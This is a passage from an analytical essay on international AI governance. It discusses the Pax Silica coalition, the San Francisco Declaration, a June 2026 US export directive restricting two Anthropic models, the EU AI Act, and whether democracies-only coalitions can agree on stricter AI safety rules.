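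The group's more committed members are no more democratic than the rest. Ten members, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They agreed on a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. Jacob Helberg, the American official who launched Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*.

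Including the Gulf states may even help with one safety problem, monitoring chips. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where advanced American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates offered a version for the whole group. The UAE's main motive is presumably to reassure Washington and keep receiving chips. Still, a country that a strict democratic club would have excluded has proposed something closer to the monitoring a safety treaty would need than anything in the Pax Silica declaration.

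### Whether the members decide what gets discussed

Governments that leave an autocracy out of a negotiation can raise subjects it would block. They may also stop discussing subjects that only the absent country cares about. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that whoever convenes a meeting also gains power, because they can set the agenda and decide whose concerns shape the debate.

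Pax Silica fits this description of the host's power fairly well. In February 2026 Helberg said that its members would take a "pro-innovation, pro-adoption approach", which he summed up as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" (New India Abroad). Four months later the 35 governments signed a statement that has "opportunity" in its title and does not address catastrophic risk. The San Francisco signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group might eventually take up model testing, but nobody has given it that task.

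The declaration probably lacks language on human rights because the American government wanted a pact about supply, not because autocratic countries joined. The seven countries that first signed it in December 2025 were all democracies in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, and their text already left out human rights. The United Arab Emirates took part in early discussions, however, so it may have had some influence.

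The G7 offers a clearer comparison because it had the same seven members in 2023 and 2026. In 2023 they endorsed a code that included outside testing, and in 2026 they didn't mention the code. By then the United States had a different president, and the host had changed from Japan to France, which was more interested in investment. Either change might explain the difference, but the members' constitutions can't, because they stayed the same.

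Turbov is more optimistic about differences in membership. He and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies with very different members and found similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. For example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wants officials to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local culture.

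This is useful evidence that different rules can serve the same purpose. It is weaker evidence about frontier risks, because hardly any government objects to accountability in principle, whereas a limit on training would require a few powerful countries to give up a great deal.

Procedure, as well as membership, affects whose views count. The UN held six months of consultations before its July dialogue on AI, and companies, campaign groups and others could contribute. During the Council of Europe negotiations, by contrast, governments moved the drafting into a closed group in early 2023, reportedly at the request of the United States. Campaign groups could comment in plenary sessions but not join the drafting. A body with many autocratic members can therefore have a more open procedure than one made up mostly of democracies.

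### Whether fear of outsiders prevents strict rules

A coalition formed to resist a rival may be unable to limit its own members. If Japan and the United States agreed to stop training larger models while China continued, both would worry about falling behind it. They would find it easier to agree on restricting China's access to chips, which would hurt China more than them.

Pax Silica is consistent with this, since its members promise to protect technology from outsiders but don't limit what they build themselves. The security exemptions in the Council of Europe's treaty are too, because few governments want to restrict their own intelligence agencies while a rival's are unrestricted.

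But including rivals doesn't seem to produce strict rules either. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, yet CEPA, a research organisation that works on transatlantic relations, finds that it sets no firm expectations for testing, disclosure or liability. If fear of outsiders were the only obstacle to strict rules, the declaration should have been stricter. Countries can also fear other members, especially when nobody can check what those members are doing.

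The European Union's AI Act is the clearest exception. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU was able to adopt these rules without waiting for the United States or China partly because few of the affected companies are European. The law also holds foreign companies that sell in Europe to the same requirements, so it doesn't simply favour them over European developers in that market.

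Even the EU worries about competition, and in the summer of 2026 it delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses by 16 months. Helberg has promised to "resist the extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulation, and an American official might see the Act that way. The EU joined Pax Silica anyway, probably because the declaration doesn't oblige it to change any law.

A coalition can avoid some of the problem by tying its rules to market access, as Europe did. This works for a model that a company wants to sell abroad, but it would do little about a secret military system or a laboratory that uses its best model only to build the next one.

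### The June directive

The United States can decide who uses American models without its partners' agreement. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings describes.

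The order applied to people based on their nationality, regardless of whether their country was an ally. A Japanese engineer lost access even though Japan had signed the Pax Silica declaration six months earlier. The signatories had promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but the declaration gave Japan no right to a warning, a hearing or an exemption. Singapore's government had described it as non-binding from the start (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025).

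The timing was awkward, because Macron's complaint at the G7 came five days later and the State Department hosted the second Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June. According to Axios, Daniel Remler, a former department adviser, said in a panel discussion that the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place", waiting for a more coherent policy. The EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty, meaning control over its own technology. Helberg called that idea "backward and counterproductive". Omran Sharaf, a senior Emirati official, said it was too early to tell how such decisions would affect his country's goal of strategic autonomy.

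If a model turned out to be dangerously good at designing pathogens, a coalition would want to be able to cut off access within hours. The American government showed in June that it can do this. But a safety shutdown should depend on what a model can do and who might misuse it. The June order was based on nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, American criminals would have kept access to the models.

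It is harder to show that this power shapes the rules other countries agree on. A government that depends on American models might avoid supporting rules that Washington dislikes. According to Brookings, Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica despite growing doubts about American reliability because middle powers had built no alternative. France at first opposed the EU joining, but the European Commission signed on 25 June, less than two weeks after the directive (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

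In February, 117 countries voted for the UN's scientific panel despite open American opposition. Dependence on American technology evidently doesn't make governments follow Washington on everything, particularly when a vote carries little risk for them. A binding rule on American developers would be a more serious test. The United States could refuse to enforce it at home and remind the other members that it controls their access to American technology.

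### Joining both sides

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and became a founding member of China's AI organisation in July. It has obvious reasons to do both, since it borders China and Russia, trades heavily with each, and sells minerals that the United States would like to buy. Neither membership limited its AI, so it could join both without breaking a commitment.

The State Department appears to have considered forbidding this in a draft letter that Reuters reported on in August. The letter would rule out belonging to "duplicative initiatives" as well. According to Brookings, it describes the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription. The draft is undated, and the department declined to comment on it.

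It is a bit odd that the letter is addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the AI opportunity statement. Bahrain, for example, had not signed the declaration, so the letter would apparently describe the requirements of a commitment Bahrain hadn't made. Neither published text mentions exclusivity. If the department sent the letter, one member would be adding a condition after the others had signed.

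There is a reasonable case for some exclusivity. The San Francisco signatories want to protect technologies that a hostile country could use for military advantage, so they won't share sensitive details with a partner that might pass them on. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some people already call Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the supply of chips. Such a club would lose much of its leverage if members gave outsiders the same benefits.

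However, a country can join China's organisation without sending any chips to Beijing. The United States can restrict what it sells to Kazakhstan without forbidding Kazakhstan to attend Chinese meetings, much as it already requires licences for chips going to Malaysia. If Washington forces members to choose sides, it could lose some of them. Turbov describes how ASEAN works with Washington on technical standards and with Beijing on China's governance plans without fully adopting either side's approach. Singapore and the Philippines belong to both ASEAN and Pax Silica, and a strict reading of the letter might make it hard for them to keep working with both sides.

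China has officially responded by presenting its rival as closed. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) describes the ten signatories as "building an exclusive small circle". The complaint is partly fair, though the United States was expecting more signatures. China's government also limits which foreign chips its companies may import, so its own idea of openness doesn't extend to every market.

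The main safety drawback of exclusive membership is that fewer countries can talk to both sides. Kazakhstan has brought opposing sides together before, when it hosted two rounds of talks in Almaty in 2013 between Iran and the major powers about Iran's nuclear programme. A country that belonged to both AI groups could host similar talks about incidents or testing, but it would be less useful as a host if one group had made it leave the other.

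### What democracies might agree on without the others

The best reason to begin with democracies is that they may be able to agree on rules that a wider group wouldn't accept. On surveillance, for example, the EU's AI Act bans scoring people on their social behaviour when this leads to unfair treatment, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and predicting from personality alone that someone will commit a crime. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public. China's government relies on extensive camera surveillance and seems very unlikely to accept such rules, let alone allow foreigners to enforce them.

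Shared courts also make promises more believable. People in all 46 Council of Europe countries can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Within the EU, the Court of Justice can fine a government that ignores a ruling. Independent newspapers, opposition parties and whistleblowers are further checks, but a determined government can hide military work from all of them.

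Trust also matters, because some safety work is dangerous to share, such as a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons. British and American officials already exchange sensitive intelligence, so they can probably share such a test more freely than either government could with China. The researcher quoted by Fortune likewise expected Pax Silica's small founding group to make early coordination on sensitive subjects easier.

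These advantages depend on members sharing laws and being committed to the rules. The EU largely meets both conditions. Pax Silica has no court and no shared standard on surveillance, and adding one would be difficult now that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are members. It has some of the trade benefits of a democratic coalition, but not as much shared law as supporters of such a coalition usually have in mind.

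Democracy also makes some promises less durable, because voters can replace the government that made them. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024, but by early 2026 American officials were rejecting global governance of AI altogether. A treaty that a legislature has ratified is harder to abandon than one a president has only signed, so a coalition has reason to insist on ratification, however long it takes.

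Democracies can put different rules in different agreements. Limits on surveillance need members that accept them on principle. Rules against losing control of a model need less political agreement, since a Chinese official and an American one can both want their systems to stay under human control. Turbov's idea of judging rules by what they achieve could help countries with different systems cooperate on this. China might test models through a state agency while the United States used private auditors, and each could accept the other's method if it reliably kept dangerous models from release.

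Each side would still need to see enough of the other's testing to know that the tests worked. The democracies could keep their surveillance rules and most sensitive tests among themselves and negotiate that access in a wider group, but only if members of one group could also take part in the other. A demand for exclusivity like the one in the State Department's draft could prevent this, depending on what American officials considered duplicative.
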